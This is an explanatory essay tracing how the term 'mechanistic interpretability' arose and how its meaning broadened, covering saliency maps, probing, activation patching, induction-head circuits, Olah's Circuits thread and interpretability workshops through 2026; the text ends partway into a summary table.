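# The Term "Mechanistic Interpretability": Its Origins and Contested Meanings

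## What kinds of research does the phrase cover, and which meanings compete?

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain how a neural network computes its outputs, usually by examining its internal parts. It belongs to the wider field of interpretability, which tries to make the behaviour or workings of machine-learning models understandable to people. The phrase entered public use in 2020. Since then some researchers have reserved it for causal explanations, while others have used it for any study of a model's internals, for the work of one group of people, or for interpretability as a whole. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a long review of the field, acknowledges that these uses do not always agree.

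### Weights, activations and a string of five letters

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. Its developers choose the layout of the steps and the training procedure, but training sets the weights, which are the numbers that govern each step. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, and the network uses the same ones for every input. Whatever procedure the network follows is therefore somewhere in the weights, although nobody wrote it.

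Activations are the numbers that the network computes internally while it processes one input. The same weights produce different activations for different inputs. Researchers can record every weight and activation and can overwrite any of them, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. But a large model has billions of these numbers, and researchers have no description of what they stand for.

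*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a short history of the term, gives the example of a language model that receives the string "ABABA" and predicts "B". A language model is a network that predicts the next token in a text. Tokens are words or fragments of words, and here each letter can count as one. Most current language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for every token in the input. Each layer of the network adds to these numbers, and GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96 layers. Some of the additions come from attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. The rest come from blocks that work on each position separately.

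Anyone could test the model on more strings to learn how reliably it continues a pattern, but that wouldn't explain how it does so. Interpretability researchers have several ways to investigate this, which yield quite different kinds of answers.

### Saliency maps, probes and interventions

A saliency map is a picture or score that shows which parts of an input most affected the output. The technique developed around image classifiers. According to *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), Simonyan and colleagues computed the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes two ways to do the same for text. One computes the gradient with respect to the numbers that represent each input token and uses its size as the token's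 score. The other deletes a token or adds noise to it and measures how much the prediction changes.

Either way, "ABABA" yields five scores, one for each letter. Suppose the last "A" and the two "B"s score highest. That pattern could come from a model that finds what followed "A" last time, or from one that has merely learned to alternate. The scores can't be used to tell which, because they relate the input to the output and leave out the computation in between. Gradient maps are also often noisy, and by 2020 a series of critical studies had made many researchers wary of them.

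Probing starts instead from a model's activations. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from them, such as part of speech. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) uses almost exactly the kind of probe needed for the example. Its probes take the activations at one position in Llama-2-7b or Llama-3-8b, two of Meta's language models, and predict a nearby token, such as the one just before. Each probe is linear, meaning that it multiplies the activations by a single matrix to give a score for every token in the vocabulary (about 32,000 tokens for Llama-2 and about 128,000 for Llama-3). The paper uses a separate probe for each layer and each distance to the predicted token.

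Given the activations at the fourth letter of "ABABA", a successful probe of this sort would return "A". (The training text would have to be varied, because in strings like this one an "A" precedes every "B", and a probe could learn to return "A" whenever the current letter is "B".) The result would show that information about the preceding letter has reached the position of the "B", but not that the model uses it, since a probe can also detect information that doesn't affect the output.

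To find out what a model uses, researchers intervene by altering an internal value and observing how the output changes. The crudest intervention, ablation, removes a component, often by setting its output to zero. Activation patching, which is more selective, replaces an activation from one input with the activation from another. For "ABABA", a suitable second input is "ACACA", which a pattern-continuing model should complete with "C". Both strings end in "A", so the final position starts out the same, and any difference in the predictions must come from information the attention heads move from earlier letters.

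The experimenter runs the model on both strings and saves the activations. Then comes a third run, on "ABABA", in which one attention head's output at the last position is swapped for its output on "ACACA", while everything downstream proceeds normally. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey with authors from several branches of the field, define the causal importance of the patched component as a simple difference:

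importance = M(normal run) − M(patched run)

M is any measure of performance, such as the model's score for "B" minus its score for "C", which is a natural choice here. If this difference were 4 in the normal run and 1 in the patched run, the head's importance on this input would be 3, and one could say that the head carries information about which letter to predict. An importance of zero is harder to interpret, because the head may be idle or another head may do the same job and compensate for its loss.

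### The circuit that completes the pattern

Patching one head shows that the head matters, but not what it does or where it gets its information. Researchers try to explain both by finding circuits. A circuit is a subgraph of a network, made of components and the connections between them, that carries out an identifiable computation. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a report from the AI company Anthropic, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) found a circuit that completes strings like "ABABA" in a very small transformer made up of only two layers of attention heads.

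Some detail about attention heads is necessary here. From the numbers at each position, a head computes three further lists: a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it compares that position's query with the key of every position j up to and including i, and turns the results into shares that add up to one:

share of position j = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √d)

The dot product q_i · k_j is large when query and key are alike, d is the length of the lists, and softmax converts the scores into shares. The head then multiplies each value by its share, adds up the results, and writes the sum to position i. When a position receives a large share, researchers say the head "attends" to it.

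The circuit needs two such heads. At each position, a previous-token head in the first layer attends mainly to the position just before and copies information about the token there into the current position. The induction head is in the second layer. Its query at the final letter represents the current token, "A". Its keys come from the information the previous-token head copied, so the key at each position represents the token before it.

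| Position | Token | Mark left by the previous-token head | Matches the current "A"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | B | A | yes |
| 3 | A | B | no |
| 4 | B | A | yes |
| 5 (current) | A | B | no |

The matches are at positions 2 and 4, which both hold "B", the letter that followed "A" each time before. The induction head attends to these positions and copies the "B", raising the model's score for "B" as the next token. The effect is the same as finding the earlier "A" and copying the letter after it, but the previous layer already made the one-place shift when it wrote the marks. If nothing matches, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to the first token and contribute nothing.

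This description is more specific than what a saliency map or a probe provides, and it can be wrong in more ways. One could test it, for example, by replacing the previous-token head's output at positions 2 and 4 with its output on "CBCBA", where a "C" precedes each "B". The marks would then be "C", the final "A" would have nothing to match, and the preference for "B" should weaken.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that a single layer is not enough for an induction head because the "B" and the later "A" initially share no information, and something has to bring them together before a head can match them. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tested this in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Ordinary one-layer transformers never developed induction heads. The team then changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key from the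 preceding position, which built in the function of the previous-token head. With that change, one-layer models gained much of the ability to use earlier text that they had lacked.

Elhage and colleagues also had evidence from the weights. They multiplied together the matrices along the path that an induction head uses and found mostly positive eigenvalues, which they considered an imperfect sign that the path looks for matching tokens and copies what it finds. The heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of English could not help. Olsson and colleagues used this behaviour to define an induction head as any head that, on a repeated random sequence, attends to the token that followed the current one last time and raises that token's score. They chose the name by analogy with inductive reasoning: what followed "A" before will probably follow it again.

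The same rule operates in ordinary prose, where it sometimes leads to wrong predictions. Olsson and colleagues found that when induction heads form during training, models become much better at completing the name "Dursley", which recurs in the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book. The models also become worse at that point at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" came before "Dursley".

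It is less settled how far the account extends to larger models. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning, a model's improvement at predicting tokens later in a text, by comparing its error on the 500th token with its error on the 50th. In small attention-only models, almost all of this improvement seemed to depend on induction heads, since it largely vanished when the researchers removed those heads. They had no such ablations for their full-scale models and called the evidence there correlational. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) extended the experiment to Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. It compared removing the 1% and 3% of heads that behave most like induction heads with removing the same number of heads at random. It also tested blocking only the heads' induction attention pattern while leaving the heads in place,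 which tests the mechanism more directly because a head may have other functions.

In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) identifies the two heads with the highest previous-token scores (2.2 and 4.11, where the first number is the layer) and two strong induction heads (5.5 and 6.9). But Olsson and colleagues also saw signs of a different route in GPT-2, in which an earlier head finds the previous "A" and copies its position, and a later head moves that position forward by one and attends to the token there. Both routes predict "B", so someone who wants to know only what the model does can ignore the difference, but a circuit account is meant to explain which route the model uses.

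Later work has found other heads that matter alongside the original induction heads. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified a second kind of induction head, which copies whole words or concepts instead of single tokens. When they disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased passages they would otherwise have copied word for word. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), removing induction heads hurt learning from examples in the prompt, but removing function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task, hurt it more. Such incomplete explanations are normal, and Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour it is supposed to account for.

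### Two communities and four senses

Two groups of researchers have done most of this work on language models. One is the natural language processing (NLP) interpretability community, which has analysed these models since about 2016, at first mainly to find out what linguistic structure they had learned. It publishes largely at computational linguistics venues and has held its own workshop there, BlackboxNLP, since 2018.

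Members of the MI community, who call their work mechanistic interpretability, came to the subject by studying circuits or out of concern that advanced AI might endanger humanity. Many had no background in NLP, and some had none in machine learning. Until mid-2023, they shared most of their findings on blogs, chat servers and forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and many NLP researchers did not know the community existed.

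Saphra and Wiegreffe, who trace this history, distinguish four senses in which people now use "mechanistic interpretability":

- Narrow technical sense: research that explains a network through causal mechanisms among its internal components.
- Broad technical sense: any research that describes a model's internals, including its weights or activations.
- Narrow cultural sense: any research that comes from the MI community.
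- Broad cultural sense: all interpretability research on AI, especially on language models.

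## Who coined the phrase, and what was it meant to exclude?

Chris Olah coined the phrase to set his own work apart from saliency maps. He worked at Google Brain, an AI research group, then started an interpretability team at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic. In 2024 he explained the name in two social media posts, which Saphra and Wiegreffe reprint.

According to the first post, Olah wanted to distinguish his research on circuits from much of the other work around 2018, especially saliency maps, which many of his colleagues at Google Brain deeply distrusted. The second post describes a walk shortly before Olah left Google, during which a senior colleague told him matter-of-factly that "all interpretability is bullshit". Saliency maps had put this colleague off the whole subject. Olah wanted a name that would show such sceptics he was doing something quite different and persuade them to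 give it a second look.

At OpenAI, Olah also used the phrase to describe his team's goal of understanding how a network's weights map to algorithms. Saphra and Wiegreffe derive "mechanistic" from "causal mechanisms", but Olah explained it in terms of weights and algorithms.

Both posts are recollections from about six years later, but they fit well with *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that opened the team's series on circuits. It described some anxiety among interpretability researchers that others did not take them seriously and found their work too qualitative. The essay responded with the history of the microscope, which apparently languished for around fifty years until Robert Hooke published drawings of what he had seen through one. The discovery of cells was also a qualitative result.

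### The case against saliency maps

Gradient-based saliency was then the dominant interpretability method in computer vision. Saphra and Wiegreffe list seven critical studies, including *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Julius Adebayo and five co-authors, most of whom worked at Google Brain. The paper tests whether the maps depend on what a network has learned.

If someone replaces a network's weights with random numbers, the network can no longer recognise a bird, so a saliency map that explained how it recognised the bird ought to change too. Adebayo's team randomised the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier trained on the labelled photographs in ImageNet, one layer at a time from the output back to the input. After each step, they computed new saliency maps for the same photographs and compared them with the originals by eye and with numerical measures of similarity.

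Plain gradient maps changed when the weights did, and so did the maps from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to mark the most important regions. Guided backpropagation failed the test. It sends a signal back from the output to the pixels and discards the negative parts along the way, which gives unusually crisp pictures. These pictures stayed much the same even after the team randomised the upper layers, which identify what the photograph shows. They also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training.

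An outline that remains after the randomisation is weak evidence of what the network learned, and probably comes more from the photograph and the method. Such pictures are still persuasive because they pick out the object, and people who see a beak and wings outlined naturally conclude that the network relied on them. In a second experiment, the team trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise the answers. Some methods again gave maps that looked much like those from properly trained networks.

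Two of the methods passed, so this doesn't justify dismissing all saliency maps, let alone all interpretability. Passing establishes little, however, because a map can depend on the network's weights without showing how the network uses the highlighted pixels.

### Reading algorithms from the weights

Olah's team wanted to explain that. They worked mainly on InceptionV1, an older image classifier with around 10,000 neurons. A neuron is a single unit of a network. In InceptionV1, it adds up numbers from the previous layer, each multiplied by a weight, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The team went through the network neuron by neuron, trying to work out what each one responds to and how the weights produce that response.

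Their most thorough example was a family of curve detectors. These neurons respond to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a particular orientation. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the neurons detect curves. Some were based on the network's weights, and others on classic neuroscience tests, such as rotating a picture until one neuron stopped firing and the next in the family started.

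A curve detector gets much of its input from simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. The connection between an early detector and a later one is a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position in the image. When the early neuron fires at a given position, it excites the later one if the weight there is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. If the two neurons prefer the same orientation, the positive weights lie along a curve, so the later neuron fires most strongly when the early detector finds a matching piece of curve at each point along the arc. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights in the same places.

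This account can be proven wrong in ways that a saliency map can't. If it is right, setting such weights by hand, without training the network, should produce working curve detectors. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, his slides for a talk to computer vision researchers, Olah (2020) reported that a small Python program had filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers, building up to curve detectors. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared the handmade neurons with the trained ones on artificial curves and found that the handmade neurons approximated the trained ones over a range of sizes and orientations.

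Another test involved the way InceptionV1 detects dog heads. Across several layers, the network has separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right. The two inhibit each other, and later neurons combine them into a detector that responds to both. When the team removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network began to misclassify animals facing right. The criticism of guided backpropagation also hardly applies to this kind of explanation, because randomising the weights would leave no circuit to describe.

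It still had serious limits. Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight in effect stands for 25 connections that need explaining. Olah estimated in 2020 that his team understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons quite well, with coverage of around 80% in the early layers. Olah and colleagues also admitted that rigorous statements about small circuits are much narrower than statements about what a whole model does, and they could only hope that many narrow statements would eventually add up to the broader ones.

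### What fell outside the name

Saliency maps were the main target, but *Zoom In* drew a wider contrast. According to Olah and colleagues, most interpretability research tried to explain an entire network's behaviour simply, and researchers disagreed about how to judge the results. Those from deep learning tended to want a benchmark, while those who studied how people use computers favoured experiments with users. Both standards measure whether a method is useful. Olah and colleagues preferred the standard of natural science, in which researchers make a claim about a particular network and try to prove it false. In his talk, Olah asked whether anyone could reverse engineer a neural network and observed that interpretability research generally didn't aim to.

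The name did not exclude gradients as such. The team often used feature visualisation, which repeatedly adjusts an image along the gradient until a chosen neuron fires strongly. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) even used gradients to study the weights. No single weight connects neurons that are several layers apart, so the team calculated the combined effect of all the weights between them by taking gradients through a version of the network with its non-linear steps removed or simplified.

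This shortcut could also mislead people. Some neurons detect the boundary of an object by responding to a change between fine and coarse texture in either direction. Earlier neurons that respond to fine texture excite or inhibit them depending on the direction. These effects cancel out in the combined weights, so the earlier neurons seem to have no influence. Methods based on weights therefore needed their own checks. The team had never objected to gradients in general, so the later return of gradient-based attribution among MI researchers was a smaller reversal than it might seem.

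Olah's account also doesn't suggest that he meant to exclude the NLP interpretability community. He was writing for a field in which, as Saphra and Wiegreffe put it, machine learning mostly meant image classification and interpretability mostly meant saliency. Saphra had earlier found that over three times as many papers at ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, referred to the main computer vision conference as to any of the computational linguistics ones. NLP researchers occasionally borrowed saliency methods but relied mainly on other techniques, including probes and the study of individual neurons, so the name would have made a much weaker distinction in NLP than the sharp one it made in computer vision.

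### "Mechanistic transparency" in 2018

The adjective "mechanistic" appeared in print well before *Zoom In*. In 2018 Daniel Filan, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, proposed "mechanistic transparency" in a post on the AI Alignment Forum. CHAI's notice of the post, *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* (2018), is dated 10 June, while the forum's listing is dated 11 July.

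Filan wanted tools that would turn a trained network into something like pseudocode, an informal outline of the algorithm the network carries out. Developers could then read the algorithm without running the system. The pseudocode might contain steps such as "sort" or "detect cats", as long as each step had its own pseudocode, and so on down to pieces a person could understand with pen and paper within an hour.

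The pseudocode had to be faithful, meaning that filling in the full details of every step should produce the original network, or one so similar that the differences were irrelevant. It also had to be understandable. Describing a 256-layer image classifier as its first 128 layers followed by its last 128 would be perfectly faithful but explain nothing. Filan wanted to see edge detectors contributing to detectors for textures and floppy ears, which would then contribute to a judgement about the picture.

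He wanted such tools for safety, because developers might use them to discover a routine for deceiving people before they deployed a system. One reader objected that programmers often find it easier to rewrite someone else's code than to understand it, and that training doesn't aim for readable code. The pseudocode for a very capable system might have so many interacting parts that no team could follow it. Filan later replied that he hoped to find some simple quantity that developers could optimise during training to make networks easier to understand.

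This is close to what Olah was attempting, and a note Filan added in January 2023 helps explain why. He wrote that conversations with Olah had probably influenced the post, and apologised for not having said so. They had talked about Olah's early circuits experiments and how standard interpretability differed from the kind called "mechanistic". If Filan remembered correctly, Olah was already using the adjective in mid-2018, which agrees with Olah's own account. The note is weaker evidence that Olah was using the full phrase then, because "mechanistic interpretability" was an established name by 2023 and Filan might have described an old conversation in current terms.

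Filan himself kept to the word "transparency". In *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment* (2020), he again wrote that he was most excited about the mechanistic type. A commenter there applied the adjective to Olah's project, writing that after several years the team was perhaps close to a "mechanistic-ish understanding" of one image classifier. The commenter doubted that the approach could work for advanced AI, because human effort already made up more than 99% of the cost of making a classifier transparent in this way. Even if that effort grew only in proportion to the network's size, a system people understood mechanistically might cost a hundred times as much as one they did not. Filan thought the goal was difficult but plausible, and worth a serious attempt because so few people had tried.

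Between Filan's two posts, in 2019, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger published a summary of Olah's views on AI safety. One idea was to use a trained model as a microscope, studying what it had learned about the world without letting it act there. Olah called the summary accurate, but asked readers to credit any new ideas to the community around *Distill*, the online journal that later published the circuits articles. He also credited his colleague Nick Cammarata with coining the term "microscope AI". In his comments on the summary, Olah called his own field simply "interpretability".

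### The wording of the Circuits thread

Saphra and Wiegreffe place the first public use of "mechanistic interpretability" in the Circuits thread, a series that *Distill* published between March 2020 and April 2021. They quote the first article, *Zoom In*, as evidence, but that article does not contain the phrase.

The words they quote, "mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights", come from the note on author contributions at the end of the article, though they present them as the article's aim. According to the note, Olah began trying to understand such implementations in 2018, which matches the year in his recollection. It also credits another team member, Gabriel Goh, with describing the mechanisms behind several neurons, and Cammarata with greatly increasing the number of neurons that the team understood "mechanistically". In the body of the article, Olah and colleagues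 preferred to write about features, circuits and "meaningful algorithms", and compared their work to cell biology.

Other texts from the thread tend to use different vocabulary. Olah's 2020 talk and the summary of *Curve Circuits* are about reverse engineering, and *Curve Circuits* uses the word "mechanics" for the way the curve neurons work. *Weight Banding* (April 2021) compares a pattern in the last layer of image classifiers to a type of tissue under a microscope. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss and colleagues compared a neural network to a compiled computer program, with the weights as its machine instructions. Olah had compared networks to code as early as 2015, and Elhage and colleagues did so again later in 2021, when they gave the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability.

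The phrase was in print by the date of that definition, but the search for its first use is inconclusive. The first use may be in one of the later Circuits articles or in a forum post from the same period, but it can't be in *Zoom In*, the usual citation.

The phrase could easily have spread for some time without appearing in an article. Olah gave a keynote on the ideas in *Zoom In* at a 2019 workshop on visualisation and AI, and presented them informally at several research institutes before the essay came out. The thread also had an open chat channel, with more than 300 members by the time of his 2020 talk. A name that Olah invented to win over sceptical colleagues would have been useful in all these settings, few of which would have left a searchable record.

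### Older uses of the words

Researchers in other fields had used similar language for much longer. Biologists and pharmacologists, for instance, distinguish mechanistic models, which represent the processes thought to produce a result, from statistical models that only fit the data. The closest precedent for Olah's phrase probably comes from toxicology. In 2004 the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on five principles for assessing models that predict a chemical's effects, such as its toxicity, from its molecular structure. The fifth is "a mechanistic interpretation, if possible".

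"Mechanistic interpretation" resembles Olah's phrase, but it refers to mechanisms in the system a model describes, while Olah's phrase refers to mechanisms inside the model. Suppose a model predicts that a substance will be more toxic to fish the more readily it dissolves in fat. The prediction has a plausible mechanistic interpretation, because such substances build up in the fish's cell membranes and disturb them. Researchers could work out every step by which a neural network predicts toxicity and still lack a mechanistic interpretation in this sense, because the network might rely on a coincidence in its training data that has no basis in biology.

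Language researchers had a closer equivalent. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that some of them used "mechanisms" for the way a network implements an algorithm internally, and cite Yonatan Belinkov's 2018 MIT doctoral thesis on what machine translation and speech recognition models represent. They connect this usage to David Marr and Tomaso Poggio, who argued in 1976 that scientists should study the nervous system at several levels, including the computation it performs, the algorithm it uses, and the mechanisms that carry out that algorithm. Belinkov was analysing the insides of neural networks around the time Olah began his work on circuits, and there is no sign that either took the word from the other.

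Olah coined the phrase in a limited sense. He took an adjective that other sciences had long used and used it to name a particular kind of interpretability research, and the current use in AI descends from his. His own account, Filan's note and the wording of *Zoom In* all support this, but they don't rule out an earlier use of the two words together. About three years also separate the conversations Filan remembered from the 2021 definition.

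## How did one team's phrase become the name of a field?

On 22 December 2021, Elhage and colleagues gave the phrase its first explicit definition, in the report that introduced induction heads. They described mechanistic interpretability as an attempt to reverse engineer the detailed computations of transformers, much as a programmer might turn a complicated binary back into readable source code. Over the next five years, other people applied the name much more broadly. Workshop organisers broadened its meaning the most, while those who taught the subject to newcomers tended to keep the original definition.

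### Reverse engineering a compiled program

A programmer writes source code in a language people can read. A compiler translates it into a binary, a long series of numbers that a processor can execute, and usually discards the names the programmer chose. A reverse engineer who has only the binary tries to recover a readable program that does the same thing.

Elhage and colleagues did something close to this with very simple transformers. They argued that the fastest way to run a computation is probably not the easiest way to understand it, so they rewrote their models in an equivalent form that would be terribly slow to run. For a model with a single layer of attention heads and nothing else, the result is a sum:

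T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)

W_E turns a token into a list of numbers, and W_U turns such a list into a score for every possible next token. The first term is the direct route from the current token to the prediction, and Id means that no information moves between positions. Each head h adds one more term, in which A^h contains the head's attention weights and W_OV^h determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to.

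Multiplying out the matrices in brackets gives a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The table for the direct route mainly records which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The tables for the heads record patterns with a gap, in which an earlier token A and a current token B make C more likely. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, but each one has a plain meaning.

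The method depended on leaving out the blocks that process each position separately, which full-size transformers have. Elhage and colleagues had made much less progress with these blocks and called this a major weakness of their work.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" proposed reverse engineering transformers into readable code for the sake of safety. The team hoped this would help explain existing safety problems, reveal new ones, and perhaps anticipate the problems of models not yet built. The only earlier project they considered comparable was the Circuits thread on vision models, and they wrote that nobody had attempted the same for language models. NLP researchers, who had been analysing language models for about five years, would later object to such claims.

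Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022), worked out the analogy part by part:

| Ordinary software | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Program binary | Weights |
| Processor or virtual machine that runs the binary | Network architecture |
| Program's memory | Activations |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction |

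Olah considered the analogy deep because it suggests how anyone could understand a system with too many possible inputs to test. A function that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, yet its code fits on one line. The weights of a network are also a finite, though very long, description of what it does with every input. Saliency maps avoid the problem by explaining the network's behaviour only near a single input. Olah warned that people who hoped for short explanations would be disappointed, because the work would be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large and complicated program.

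The analogy is weakest in the last row. A line of code such as "y = x + 5" means little to someone who doesn't know what x and y stand for. Reverse engineers must work this out without the original names, and sometimes they must first decide where one variable ends and the next begins. In ordinary software this is often manageable because most bytes hold a single thing, which is easier for programmers to think about and more efficient for processors to handle.

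A neural network doesn't come with a list of its variables, and a single neuron often doesn't correspond to a single variable. Suppose a network represents cars and cats with two neurons, where the first neuron's value is car + cat and the second's is car − cat. Each neuron alone would seem to respond to an odd mixture, but half their sum gives "car" and half their difference gives "cat". Researchers have to find these combinations before they can make sense of the weights that connect the neurons to the next layer.

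Olah thought that some layers encourage neurons to have one meaning each because they apply a function to each neuron separately, much as a processor that works on bytes encourages programmers to keep each item in its own byte. But many neurons are still polysemantic, meaning that they have several meanings, and the move to language models added a further problem. Elhage and colleagues had pointed out that the running list of numbers a transformer keeps for each token has no natural units. One could rotate the whole list, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

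It was also hard to define what researchers should look for. Olah called the variables "features" and considered several definitions. Defining a feature as a property that people can name, such as a curve or a car, leaves out anything people don't understand, while defining it as any function of the input lets in arbitrary mixtures of cars and cats. He preferred to think of features as the independent units into which a network's representation can be divided, but admitted that this was fuzzier. Reverse engineers of ordinary software know that the source code had variables, but nobody wrote source code for a neural network, so there may be no correct list of variables to recover.

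Olah concluded that finding and understanding these variables was arguably the central task of mechanistic interpretability. This broadened the term. A study that identified features without explaining how the network computes with them could now count as the main work, whereas under the 2021 definition it would only have been preparation.

### From online forums to conferences

After several of the Circuits researchers moved to Anthropic, they started a second series, the Transformer Circuits thread, on language models and used the phrase much more often in it. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the phrase's popularity to this series. They note that the report on induction heads also excited NLP researchers, because earlier studies had described individual attention heads, while the report explained how pairs of heads worked together.

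The phrase first spread online, partly through tutorials such as a popular 2022 guide by Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the 2021 report. It also became the name of a team at a second company, Google DeepMind. Nanda leads that team, according to *AI Interpretability*, a page from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

In slides for a talk on their paper, Saphra and Wiegreffe say the first self-described mechanistic interpretability papers at a conference appeared at the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Their paper cites the GPT-2 small circuit study *Interpretability in the Wild* and work by Nanda and colleagues on small networks that learn modular arithmetic. Both tried to explain how a network carries out a particular task, which fits the 2021 definition well.

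An invitation-only meeting at MIT in May 2023 was broader in scope. In *Provably Safe AGI*, a talk for the meeting, Omohundro (2023) sketched how AI technologies based on mathematical proof could keep people safe as developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. He started from forecasts of when AGI would arrive and surveys about human extinction, and argued that existing alignment methods were too "soft" to provide hard guarantees. One talk is weak evidence about a whole meeting, but this one fits the narrow cultural sense more easily than either technical sense. Saphra and Wiegreffe mention that the speakers also included established NLP interpretability researchers, so even the community's own meeting included outsiders.

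### What the workshops invited

The first academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability took place at ICML in Vienna on 27 July 2024. *Mechanistic interpretability workshop happening at ICML 2024* (2024), an announcement on the AI Alignment Forum, called it a "lagging indicator" that the subject was gaining legitimacy as an academic field.

On the workshop's page for ICML (2024), the organisers defined the subject as reverse engineering a network's algorithms into "human-understandable mechanisms", often by examining weights and activations to identify circuits. The definition no longer mentioned programmers, binaries or transformers. The word "often" made circuits typical of the field but not required. The conference's own listing, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* by Barez, Chan and colleagues, gave a shorter version, in which researchers study both a network's learned algorithms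 and its "internal structure".

The organisers still had a fairly clear idea of what lay outside the field. They asked where mechanistic interpretability provided value in a fair comparison with linear probes. They also called representation engineering, which reads and adjusts broad concepts in a model's activations, a "non-mechanistic" baseline. But they accepted papers on any topic if the authors argued convincingly that the work advanced the field. In the announcement, they also welcomed work that was not "traditional" mechanistic interpretability, as long as it brought people closer to a principled understanding of model internals.

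The organisers accepted 93 papers. Judging by their titles, the first-prize paper studied how concepts are arranged geometrically in language models, and the second-prize paper presented a method for reading information from activations. A paper on circuits came third. The organisers also gave a separate heading to superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. They were particularly interested in sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to split activations into separate features. The search for variables that Olah had described in 2022 had become a research topic of its own.

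About three weeks later, researchers met in Boston for the first New England Mechanistic Interpretability (NEMI) workshop. Despite the workshop's name, NEMI's call for submissions, *New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Series* (2024), welcomed "all aspects of interpretability". Max Tegmark of MIT helped organise both this workshop and the one in Vienna, so rival schools do not explain the difference in wording.

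The workshop series moved from ICML to NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, in December 2025. The organisers invited papers that "advance our ability to use the internal states of neural networks to understand them" and promised an "expansive view" of what could further the field (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025). This is very nearly the broad technical sense, and a good probe would qualify. One of the organisers was Sarah Wiegreffe (NeurIPS, 2025), who had helped to distinguish the four senses a year earlier.

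The second New England workshop, NEMI (2025), went further and listed probes and feature attribution among its topics of interest, alongside activation patching. Feature attribution includes saliency maps, and Olah had wanted a name that would separate his work from them. About five years after that name entered public use, a workshop that carried it included saliency maps in its scope. NEMI (2026) kept probes and feature attribution on the list and again invited work on all aspects of interpretability. By then Naomi Saphra was on its senior programme committee.

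The phrase also returned to computer vision. In 2025 Rott Shaham, Gandelsman and colleagues offered a workshop, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision*, at CVPR, the main conference in that field. Their Manifund proposal, *The first workshop on mechanistic interpretability for vision*, described interpretability research as shifting towards language models and leaving a gap in the understanding of vision models. It presented the approach, which had begun with an image classifier, as an opportunity for vision researchers. Its definition was also broad, covering what a network's representations encode as well as which algorithm the network performs.

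Tutorials defined the term more narrowly. ICML's *Tutorial on Mechanistic Interpretability for Language Models* (2025) described a sub-field of interpretability that tries to understand a network by reverse engineering its internal computations. ECIR's *Tutorial on Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gave much the same account to researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, where the approach was still "largely unexplored". BlackboxNLP, the NLP interpretability community's own workshop, also used the phrase narrowly. Its *Call for Papers* (2025) explained mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering and listed it alongside saliency and probing, both of which NEMI had placed under mechanistic interpretability that same year.

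In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno proposed a third edition of the main workshop series for ICML 2026 and briefly defined the subject as "the study of how neural networks function". Read literally, this definition could include even experiments on a model's outputs alone. The call for papers, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), invited work on "all aspects of mechanistic interpretability", a description useful only to readers who already know what the term means.

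| Date | Text | How it describes the field or its scope | Closest sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Elhage and colleagues | Reverse engineering the computations of transformers | Narrow technical |
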